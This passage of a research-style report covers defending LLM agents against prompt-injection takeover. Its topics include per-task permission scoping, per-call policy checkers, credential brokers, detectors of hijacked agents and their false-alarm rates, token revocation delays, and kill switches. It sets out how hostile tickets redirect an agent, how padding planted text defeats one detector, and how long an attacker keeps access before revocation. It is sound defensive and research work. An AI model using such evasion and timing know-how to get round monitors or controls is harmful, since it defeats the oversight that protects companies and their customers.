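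*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the permissions their tools needed. Six connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and its permissions allowed it to delete emails although the interface offered only reading. The vendors may have changed this since. Some of the excess has nothing to do with unpredictable work, because a connector has a fixed list of tools and its owner could have worked out the right permissions beforehand.

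### Choosing scopes for each task

An agent's permissions are easier to fit to each task than an employee's. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could set up a person's access afresh for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining a permission ceiling set by the agent's role, a classifier that reads the task, and rules against dangerous combinations.

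MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, is a worked-out version of per-task scopes.

1. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
2. An ordinary program looks up which scopes permit each call and picks the cheapest combination that covers the whole plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.
3. If the combination includes a scope that the user hasn't granted, the program asks her. She can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse.
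4. The program checks every call against the granted scopes before forwarding it.

Suppose a task has to read one email and send one, and the available scopes are "read", which permits 10 operations, "send", which permits 2, and "full access", which permits 60. The program requests "read" and "send" because their total is 12 operations rather than 60. In Google Calendar, however, 24 of 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way, so choosing the smallest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total.

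The researchers tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. It added only 1–6% to the time a task took. They also asked language models to choose the scopes, giving them the list and an instruction to follow least privilege. Three commercial models found the minimal set for 70–83% of requests, and two open models for 20–34%. GPT-5's choices permitted on average 3–12% more operations than necessary, while one open model's permitted more than twice as many for tasks that spanned several applications. Models also sometimes chose scopes too narrow for the task to succeed.

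However, the models were graded against MiniScope's own answers, which were based on a crude measure of danger, the number of operations a scope works with. This measure counts reading a calendar and deleting one equally. For Google Calendar, it rates the scope for reading public events as more dangerous than the general scope for reading events, because the public one works with more operations. A model that picked the public scope for a task about public events might have made the more cautious choice and still been marked wrong.

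A more serious limit is that a scope can't single out one customer's records, so it doesn't stop the ticket attack. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't cover attacks that stay within a granted scope.

### Rules checked before each call

Closing that gap means checking the arguments of a call as well as its name. Common software for building agents doesn't do this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, found that all three control which tools an agent has but don't authorize each call.

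*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules such as "the lookup tool may run if the customer is Ortega", and the checker blocks any call that no rule allows. This is safer than listing what is forbidden, because a forgotten rule only causes a refusal, whereas a list of forbidden commands has to cover everything harmful. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, in which 69.0–98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method.

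Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every ticket, so in Progent a language model writes it. The model drafts the first version from only the user's request and the available tools, before the agent has read any untrusted text. As the agent works, the model may propose changes based on what the tools return, which may include text written by an attacker. A solver, a separate program that can prove whether one set of conditions fits inside another, therefore compares the old and new policies. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval.

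Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. In this test, the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions to simulate a careless user. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Attacks designed to defeat Progent raised the success rate only slightly, although the researchers tried only three kinds.

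Progent's results for policies written by models look much better than MiniScope's. The model's first policy, with no later updates, brought the attack success rate on AgentDojo down to 2.5%. But MiniScope counted permissions that a task didn't need, while Progent counted planted attacks that worked. A policy can be too broad and still stop a benchmark's attacks if they happen to require something unrelated to the task. An attacker who knew the policy would instead request actions it allowed.

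Narrow permissions are also easier to set for benchmark tasks than for real tickets. Shi and colleagues attribute the fixed first policy's success to the clearly defined goals of many AgentDojo tasks. They also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. The support agent's most dangerous operation is a read, so an owner who copied this arrangement would have to treat the customer lookup as sensitive.

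### Deriving the permitted call from the request

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that even detailed permissions are the wrong tool. In their example, a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. A permission written beforehand can't contain the right amount, because that depends on a balance nobody has looked up yet. A $500 cap would still let the agent pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

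In PAuth, the services receive the user's request as well as the call. Each service has a language model translate the request, once, into a formula for the call it should expect. In one example, Chase's formula is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it on the way. If Citi reports $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but won't make one of $101 without asking the user. Because ordinary code makes the comparison, hostile text that reaches the agent can't change the result.

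PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the researchers' test and blocked all 634 hostile calls, which changed amounts or recipients, substituted tools or skipped conditions. Forty-four of the legitimate tasks needed at least three calls, so approving each call by hand would have been tedious.

The perfect score partly reflects the researchers' assumptions that the request is unambiguous, the user reviews it carefully, and the service's model translates it correctly. They expect translation mistakes on harder tasks, but argue that most would cause unnecessary questions to the user rather than breaches. The services also have to run a language model and sign their data, which a company cannot make its suppliers do. Surapani and colleagues, discussing PAuth, warn that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

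The approach suits payments and refunds well, because the request determines the operation. A request like "Find out why exports fail" leaves the operations almost entirely open, so a service could not derive a useful formula from it, and every step of the investigation would lead to a question.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

MiniScope includes a broker, a program that holds the credentials and makes calls on the agent's behalf. The agent receives a session token that doesn't work at Gmail, and MiniScope attaches the real credential after checking the call. Commercial versions are appearing too. According to Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*, 1Password's integration with OpenAI's coding agent Codex supplies secrets to an approved process while it runs and doesn't write them to disk.

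A broker removes the need to paste keys into chatbots, a practice Token Security found, and it would leave fewer stray tokens in files for an agent such as PocketOS's to find. An attacker who takes over the agent can't steal the credential, so he loses access when the session ends. But a broker that forwards every request doesn't narrow the agent's permissions, because the agent can still misuse the credential through the broker.

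Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design in which the broker carries out only the operation that a user has approved, in a standard description. The broker still has to be the agent's only means of access, because an agent that can open a browser where the user is logged in can bypass it. A hosted broker also gathers many customers' credentials in one place, which made Drift worth attacking. Using a broker seems to add little delay, since MiniScope's 1–6% includes this step.

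### Asking a person

MiniScope, Progent and PAuth each ask a person when the agent needs something outside its limits. How narrow the permissions stay therefore depends on how often the system asks and how carefully the person reads each request.

In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of requests to a Gmail agent, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The figures aren't comparable, because one is a share of requests and the other a share of policy updates. Neither study involved ordinary people at work. Progent's best result, no successful attacks, came from reviewers whom the researchers assumed to have strong security awareness.

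At MiniScope's rates, a support agent that handles 500 tickets a day would ask for approval 90 to 300 times. At 20 seconds each, the requests would take a reviewer 30 to 100 minutes. If an attacker took over one ticket in a thousand and each takeover triggered a request, the reviewer would see a hostile one about every second day, among 180 to 600 harmless ones. Few people would still be reading closely by then. Token Security reports that users often end up approving everything automatically, and Sharma and colleagues expect the same.

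People also avoid approval prompts by choosing "always allow", which is reasonable for a request they have seen many times but turns per-task access back into standing access. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users commonly had to choose between granting unrestricted access to files and using a workflow that kept stopping for approval.

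Leaving the decision to the agent doesn't work well either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 model agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The Model Context Protocol already lets a tool server attach hints about what a tool does, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them.

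### Access that the agent creates

Agents also create access that did not exist when the task began. Suppose the support agent launches a cloud machine to reproduce a customer's bug. Its credential permits only creating a machine, and the machine costs less than the spending limit. But the cloud service gives the new machine an identity with administrator rights, perhaps because somebody set that as the default. The agent can run commands on the machine, so it now has administrator rights, even though every check worked correctly.

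Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that permission to obtain something should not include permission to use whatever arrives. In their design, a broker receives the new machine, account or key and holds it in quarantine. The broker checks with the provider what the resource can do, compares that with the task's limits, and only then gives the agent a handle for using it through the broker, so the agent never receives the raw credential.

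The limits cover more than money, because an agent allowed one helper could sign up for a free one four times without spending anything. A refund returns the price of a service but may leave its key working. Another problem is what Rashidi calls "lingering authority", in which a permission granted for one part of a task stays valid after that part is finished. An agent that creates an API key with no expiry date during a ten-minute task has given itself standing access, even if its own credential was short-lived.

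In Zhu and Wang's tests, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test that started real containers, none of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorized start. They wrote the sequences themselves, so the tests mainly show that the logic does what they intended. It is less certain that cloud providers supply the necessary facts. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of material from five sources, and none contained everything a broker would need to decide. Cloud companies already solve part of the problem. AWS requires separate permissions for launching a machine and for attaching a particular role to it, so the owner of the support agent could at least withhold the second permission today.

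### What narrowing does to the reach

To illustrate the benefit, suppose each of the agent's 500 daily tasks has an independent 0.1% chance of a takeover, for example because one ticket in a hundred is hostile and one hostile ticket in ten succeeds. The chance of at least one takeover in a day is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Suppose also that the database holds 20,000 customers' records, that a takeover exposes everything the credential can read, and that an ordinary task needs one record.

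Any takeover of an agent with standing access exposes the whole database. Issuing a credential for each task limits the exposure to one record, which is the attacker's own if he filed the ticket. But some tasks need access to every record, such as finding all the customers a billing error affected. The last column assumes ten such tasks a day.

| | Standing access | Per-task credentials, every task narrow | Per-task credentials, ten tasks need every record |
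|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one takeover in a day | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Chance that the whole database is exposed in a day | 39% | 0% | 1% |
| Average number of records exposed in a day | about 7,900 | 0.5 | about 200 |

Narrow credentials cut the average exposure by a factor of about 40 even with ten broad tasks a day, though they don't make takeovers rarer. Those ten tasks account for almost all the remaining exposure. The chance of losing the whole database passes 90% within five working days with standing access, but takes a year of 250 working days to reach that level with per-task credentials and the ten broad tasks. A person could properly review ten requests a day, so approval is probably most useful for those tasks.

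The 0.1% is an illustration, since nobody has published a rate for real companies. In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers agreed that one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. This suggests the rate isn't negligible, but 1Password didn't ask how many tasks the agents had done or whether the instructions were malicious. If the true rate were a hundred times lower than 0.1%, the daily chance would be 0.5%, and the chance over 250 working days would still be about 71%.

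The calculation probably understates the risk of the broad tasks. An agent that reads all 20,000 records also reads whatever any customer has typed into them. An attacker could put instructions in the notes on his own account and wait for a task with wide access. For these tasks the company also needs to limit what the agent can do after reading, for example by letting it write a report only to one internal folder.

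### An experiment that would settle it

Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation and permission systems against one another on a shared benchmark. Each system is tested on its own tasks with its own measure of success, and descriptions of synthetic tasks tend to include what the agent needs. A company could run a better test by replaying a month of its real tickets, including the strange ones, in a copy of its systems. It would run the same agent under standing access, per-task scopes, per-call rules and checks derived from the request, with and without human approval.

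Surapani and colleagues want such systems judged by false refusals, the burden on users and delay, as well as by attacks stopped. Zhou and Zhang would also count the unauthorized effects that remain possible, whether or not an attack used them. That count would have shown whether Progent's model-written policies were narrow in general or only narrow enough to do well on the benchmark. With 3,000 tickets under each arrangement, the company could estimate the loss in completed work to within about two percentage points.

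To make the experiment realistic, approvers should also review requests alongside their normal work, and hostile requests should be as rare as they are in practice. The company's own administrators should write any fixed rules, because Rashidi found that every enforcement system in the 39 papers takes the policy's author for granted and doesn't address mistakes in the policy.

If the agent finished nearly as many tickets with narrow permissions as with broad ones and asked only a few questions a day, the company could keep access narrow for that kind of work. The result would probably differ by job. Billing questions need the same few records each time, so narrow permissions should rarely get in the way. Debugging is harder to do with narrow permissions, and if engineers kept choosing "always allow" to get it done, the company would have to accept broad access for that agent or keep untrusted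 text away from it.

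## Whether defenders can recognize and stop a misused agent in time

When an agent's permissions have to stay broad, a company depends on noticing misuse and stopping it. A misused agent makes permitted calls from a known account, and its normal behaviour varies from ticket to ticket, so the security team has no fixed pattern to compare it with.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find agents that employees run without approval, paired an agent with a "behavioural twin" that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. Rules that considered only behaviour had to flag both or neither. The study concludes that a detector should check whether the company has authorized the tool. That check works for unapproved agents but not for a hijacked support agent, because the company has authorized it.

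### What the log can prove

If a customer database logs that somebody read Ortega's record at 10:02, the credential used for the read determines what an investigator can learn from the entry.

| Credential | What the log entry contains | Who could have made the call |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | account=reporting, from=10.0.4.17 | The reporting program, the support agent on any ticket, or a thief inside the company's network |
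| Maria's own token, replayed by a thief | user=maria, from=203.0.113.50 | Maria in a new place, an agent using her token, or the thief |
| Delegated token | user=maria, actor=support-agent, token=7f3c, from=10.0.4.17 | The support agent, on any ticket it was handling for Maria |

In the replayed case, the unfamiliar address is the only sign of theft. It becomes a weak sign if Maria also lets cloud-hosted agents use her token, because their addresses would be unfamiliar too. The delegated token's log entry would be the same whether the agent read the record because of Ortega's own ticket or an attacker's.

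To tell these apart, the host program has to record which ticket it was handling when it requested token 7f3c. An investigator can then trace the token to the ticket and see that somebody other than Ortega filed it. OAuth has no standard field for a ticket number, so the company has to build this link itself. Ordinary code can then compare the two names before each lookup, without anyone reading the log.

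### Signals that remain

Without such a link, defenders have to rely on indirect signals, and these reveal theft better than misdirection.

| Signal | Stolen token | Misdirected agent | Harmless cause of the same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Bulk exports | Perhaps one extra record | A search for every customer a billing error affected |
| Destination | Data goes to an unknown address | Data goes into a ticket reply, as usual | A customer asks for invoices at a new address |
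| Client software and network | An unfamiliar program or location | No change | The company moves the agent to another data centre |
| Actions unrelated to the task | Calls when no ticket is open | A lookup of another customer | One customer has two accounts |

The Drift attackers would have set off the first three because they exported records in bulk with their own tools, partly through Tor. An attacker who uses a ticket to get one competitor's invoices may set off only the last, which is the hardest to check because a person or a system has to judge what the task required.

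A company can also plant an invented customer in its database and raise an alarm whenever an agent reads that record. No ordinary ticket would mention this customer, though a search across all customers would trigger the alarm. The alarm would miss an attacker who asks for a real competitor by name.

### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers have built many detectors that score an agent's sequence of tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the mixed test sets. A real company would hope for far fewer. The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on this:

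share of true alarms = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of sessions that an attacker has hijacked, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags.

One detector that researchers built used the agent's choice of tools and the lengths of the session and of the tools' results. On a synthetic benchmark, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 15 true alarms and 188 false ones, so 7.6% of its alarms would be true. That share would rise to 11.7% without the harmless sessions that were deliberately difficult to classify.

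Detectors that did better on this benchmark had partly learned how its data were made. One that read the full text of each session was nearly perfect on the benchmark but no better than guessing on AgentDojo. The simple detector relied on the length of tool results, and adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut its catch rate from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't check whether the longer text would still mislead an agent.

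AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, carried over best of the detectors. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's calls, but not the results of those calls, and asks whether the latest call pursues a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, a version using an open model caught 90% of hijacked sessions and flagged 17% of harmless ones, while a version using Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 88% and flagged only 4%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about 10% of the open version's alarms and 32% of the Claude version's would be correct. But on the synthetic benchmark, the Claude version flagged 31% of harmless sessions, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

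*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports somewhat better figures on a different benchmark. A language model that audited agents' actions flagged 81.5% of unsafe runs and 11.8% of safe ones. A second version, which used tuned rules to decide when to call the auditor, flagged 72.8% of unsafe runs and 5.9% of safe ones, with less than a third as many tokens. If 2% of runs were attacks, the full audit would raise about seven false alarms for each true one, and the second version about four.

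The support agent's attack rate may well be lower. With 500 tickets a day and the 0.1% takeover rate assumed in the previous section, if AlignmentCheck performs as it did on AgentDojo, the Claude version would raise about 19 false alarms a day and one true alarm about every two days. The open version would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

Nobody appears to have published detection figures for a company's production agents. Abbasi and colleagues scored recorded sessions after they had ended, so they measured whether a detector could identify a hijacking but not whether it could prevent one. Their attackers also did not try to evade the detectors. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alarms. A company could do this by running a monitor silently for a month and planting a few hostile tickets.

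### Why cancelling a credential takes time

Once a team decides to cut off an agent, it has several things to cancel.

1. The team revokes the refresh token at the authorization server, which then refuses to issue new access tokens for it. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, require servers that follow their standard to support this. They only recommend that servers also support revoking access tokens.
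2. Access tokens already in use may keep working. Some are mere reference numbers, which a service must look up at the authorization server on every call, so the next call after revocation fails. Others are self-contained, like the delegated token in the earlier example. The service checks the signature and expiry time itself and never asks whether anyone has revoked the token, so it works until it expires.
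3. API tokens and service-account secrets have no authorization server behind them in most cases. Somebody has to find each one and delete it at the service that issued it. If the support agent shares its database account with the reporting program, cancelling the account stops both.
4. Vendors and sub-agents may hold credentials of their own. Revoking a refresh token disables every copy of it, but a token that a sub-agent obtained by exchange is a separate credential. So is a grant that another employee gave the same vendor.

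Microsoft's login system, Entra ID, issues self-contained tokens. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on the security company ERNW's Insinuator blog, an attacker's access token can work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account. Microsoft considers a lookup on every call too expensive. It also tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

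*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an incident-response tool to revoke all of a user's tokens with one request to the authorization server. That would save time when nobody has a complete list of the tokens, although the user would also have to log in again everywhere. The draft's February version was due to expire on 29 August.

### The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile

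A service could avoid looking up every token if the authorization server notified it of changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for this purpose, covering "human or robotic users". A transmitter, such as the company's login system, sends a receiver, such as the ticket service, the type of event, the account or session concerned, and often the time and reason. Event types include a revoked session, a changed credential and a new risk level. If the login system reports that it has revoked the support agent's session, the ticket service can refuse the agent's token before it expires.

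The draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets minimum requirements for products. It standardizes the message but leaves the response to the receiver. A product has to support only one of three uses, so one that reports only changes in device compliance would meet the requirements. The profile also fits people better than programs, because the credential types it lists include passwords, PINs, certificates and security keys but not API keys or client secrets, although two companies can agree on additional types. Receivers may also collect messages by polling, in which case the delay depends partly on how often they poll.

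Microsoft has built the largest tested system for rejecting tokens after a security event. It aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured how long four Microsoft services took to reject a token after such an event. SharePoint and Teams usually needed 10–40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. All four enforced network location rules immediately. These timings are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

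Early token revocation is limited more by how few services support it than by its speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33 supported it. Azure Key Vault and Azure Storage, where an intruder would look for secrets and backups, showed no sign of support. The program requesting a token also chooses whether to ask for one that can be revoked early, so a thief with a refresh token that isn't bound to a device can ask for an ordinary one. Some revocable tokens last up to 28 hours because quick revocation is supposed to make expiry less important. If no event triggers revocation, these tokens give a thief access for longer than ordinary ones would.

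Support for programs' accounts is narrower still. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the main interface to the company's cloud services. The only events that trigger revocation are the account being disabled, deleted or found to be at high risk. Microsoft excludes managed identities, which it recommends as a way to avoid stored secrets. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a practitioner who deleted a program's account and could still use its token for up to 24 hours after the token was issued. He suspected a licensing restriction, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since.

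### Withdrawing authority from a chain of agents

Suppose the support agent and a finance agent both delegate work to the billing agent, which uses a tax agent run by an outside firm. If the company withdraws the support agent's delegation, it has to work out which other agents should lose access.

Cancelling everything downstream would stop the billing and tax agents, although the finance agent still needs them. If the finance agent had never delegated to the billing agent, both should lose their authority, but a company that searches only its own records would miss the tax agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that covers both cases. An agent should lose its authority only if every path of delegation leading to it used the withdrawn link. In symbols, withdrawing link e from a network G cancels

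reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

which is every agent that had authority before the withdrawal, minus every agent that still has it afterwards.

Each delegation and withdrawal carries a signature, and each agent's owner signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. A service can therefore check which agents have lost authority without contacting a central server, and an owner can't make a working agent look disconnected by leaving a delegation off the list. For a network of 2,000 agents, checking the proof took about half a second.

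The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals of authority from workflows they had run in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Cancelling everything downstream gave the intended result in 35.7% of cases. Searching only one company's agents gave it in 49.0%, and missed agents in all 880 cases where authority should have ended in another organization. VERA was right every time, as expected, since its own rule defined the right answer. The workflows were also written for the test.

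The research also describes an easy programming mistake, which is to evaluate each withdrawal separately. If the company withdraws both the support agent's and the finance agent's delegations, the program will find each time that the other delegation still supports the billing agent, and cancel nothing. In simulated networks, this mistake left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of cases.

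VERA doesn't address how quickly notice of a withdrawal arrives. Its rule would also be wrong for a hijacked billing agent, because the finance agent's delegation would keep that agent running. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent may require cancelling everything it holds. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) cancels every token descended from a revoked one, which is disruptive but a safer default in an emergency. *AgentCap* (2026) avoids stale information by checking every link in the chain for revocation at each verification, never relying on a stored result. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, so a company could restrict sub-agents before cancelling their credentials.

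Cancelling tokens may not stop work already in progress. Zhou and Zhang point out that a queued message can still go out after someone withdraws its approval, so the team also has to clear the queue.

### A five-minute attack and a one-hour response

Suppose the support agent's host renews its 60-minute access token at 10:00. At 10:20 an attacker uses a hostile ticket to take over the agent, and by 10:25 he has what he wants, roughly the speed of the fastest ARTEX case. Assume, generously, that a correct alarm goes off at 10:20. The host automatically renews the token at 11:00, and the security team responds at 11:20.

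| Response | When the token stops working | Time available to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Team revokes the refresh token, and the service doesn't check back | 12:00 | 100 minutes |
| Team revokes both tokens, and the service checks on every call | 11:20 | 60 minutes |
| Alarm revokes the refresh token automatically, and the service doesn't check back | 11:00 | 40 minutes |
| Alarm revokes the session automatically, and a message reaches the service within 40 seconds | Before 10:21 | Under a minute |

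Only the last response interrupts the attack. If the message took five minutes, as it sometimes did for Exchange, the attacker would finish just before it arrived. The slower responses still help against an intruder who stays for days or returns, as in the Drift campaign. An access token that lasts five minutes and covers one ticket would limit the attacker about as much as an automatic response delayed by five minutes, without needing an alarm.

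A company can respond faster to a misdirected agent than to a stolen token. The agent's token is still in the host program, so the company can stop the host, or have its broker refuse the agent's calls, without waiting for any token to expire. This is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to be able to halt an agent immediately. Halting the agent doesn't affect a token that an attacker has already copied, so a team that can't tell theft from misdirection has to halt the agent and also treat the token as stolen.

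### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

The timeline is a strong argument for automatic shutdown, since no security team can read an alarm, investigate it and act within five minutes every time. But most of the alarms that would trigger a shutdown will be false.

If each alarm from the Claude version of AlignmentCheck stopped the support agent until somebody responded an hour later, and 500 tickets a day arrived evenly around the clock, there would be a false alarm about every 75 minutes of work, and the agent would be off about 44% of the time. With the open version, it would be off nearly 80% of the time. Anyone who could file a suspicious-looking ticket could shut down customer support on purpose.

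*Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a false positive takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but that a detector which interrupts every build will lose its users' trust within a day. The team will then probably turn off the automatic response.

Holding one ticket is much less disruptive than stopping the agent. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each held ticket, 19 false alarms a day take about an hour and a half. That is roughly three and a half hours of work for each takeover caught, a small burden compared with a leaked customer database. This assumes that the monitor can judge each call before the host makes it, which Abbasi and colleagues didn't test, and that the reviewer keeps paying attention despite seeing some forty harmless tickets for each hostile one.

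Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security vendor Orchid, similarly recommends a targeted kill switch in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026). Teams would use it after comparing an agent's approved purpose with its actual behaviour. For the support agent, a company could reserve the full switch for events with few harmless causes, such as somebody using the agent's token from outside the company's network. Entra ID enforced location rules without measurable delay in ERNW's tests. If the agent looked up a customer who didn't file the ticket, the company would hold only that ticket. The customer with two accounts would wait a few minutes for a reply, and the reply to the attacker would never be sent.
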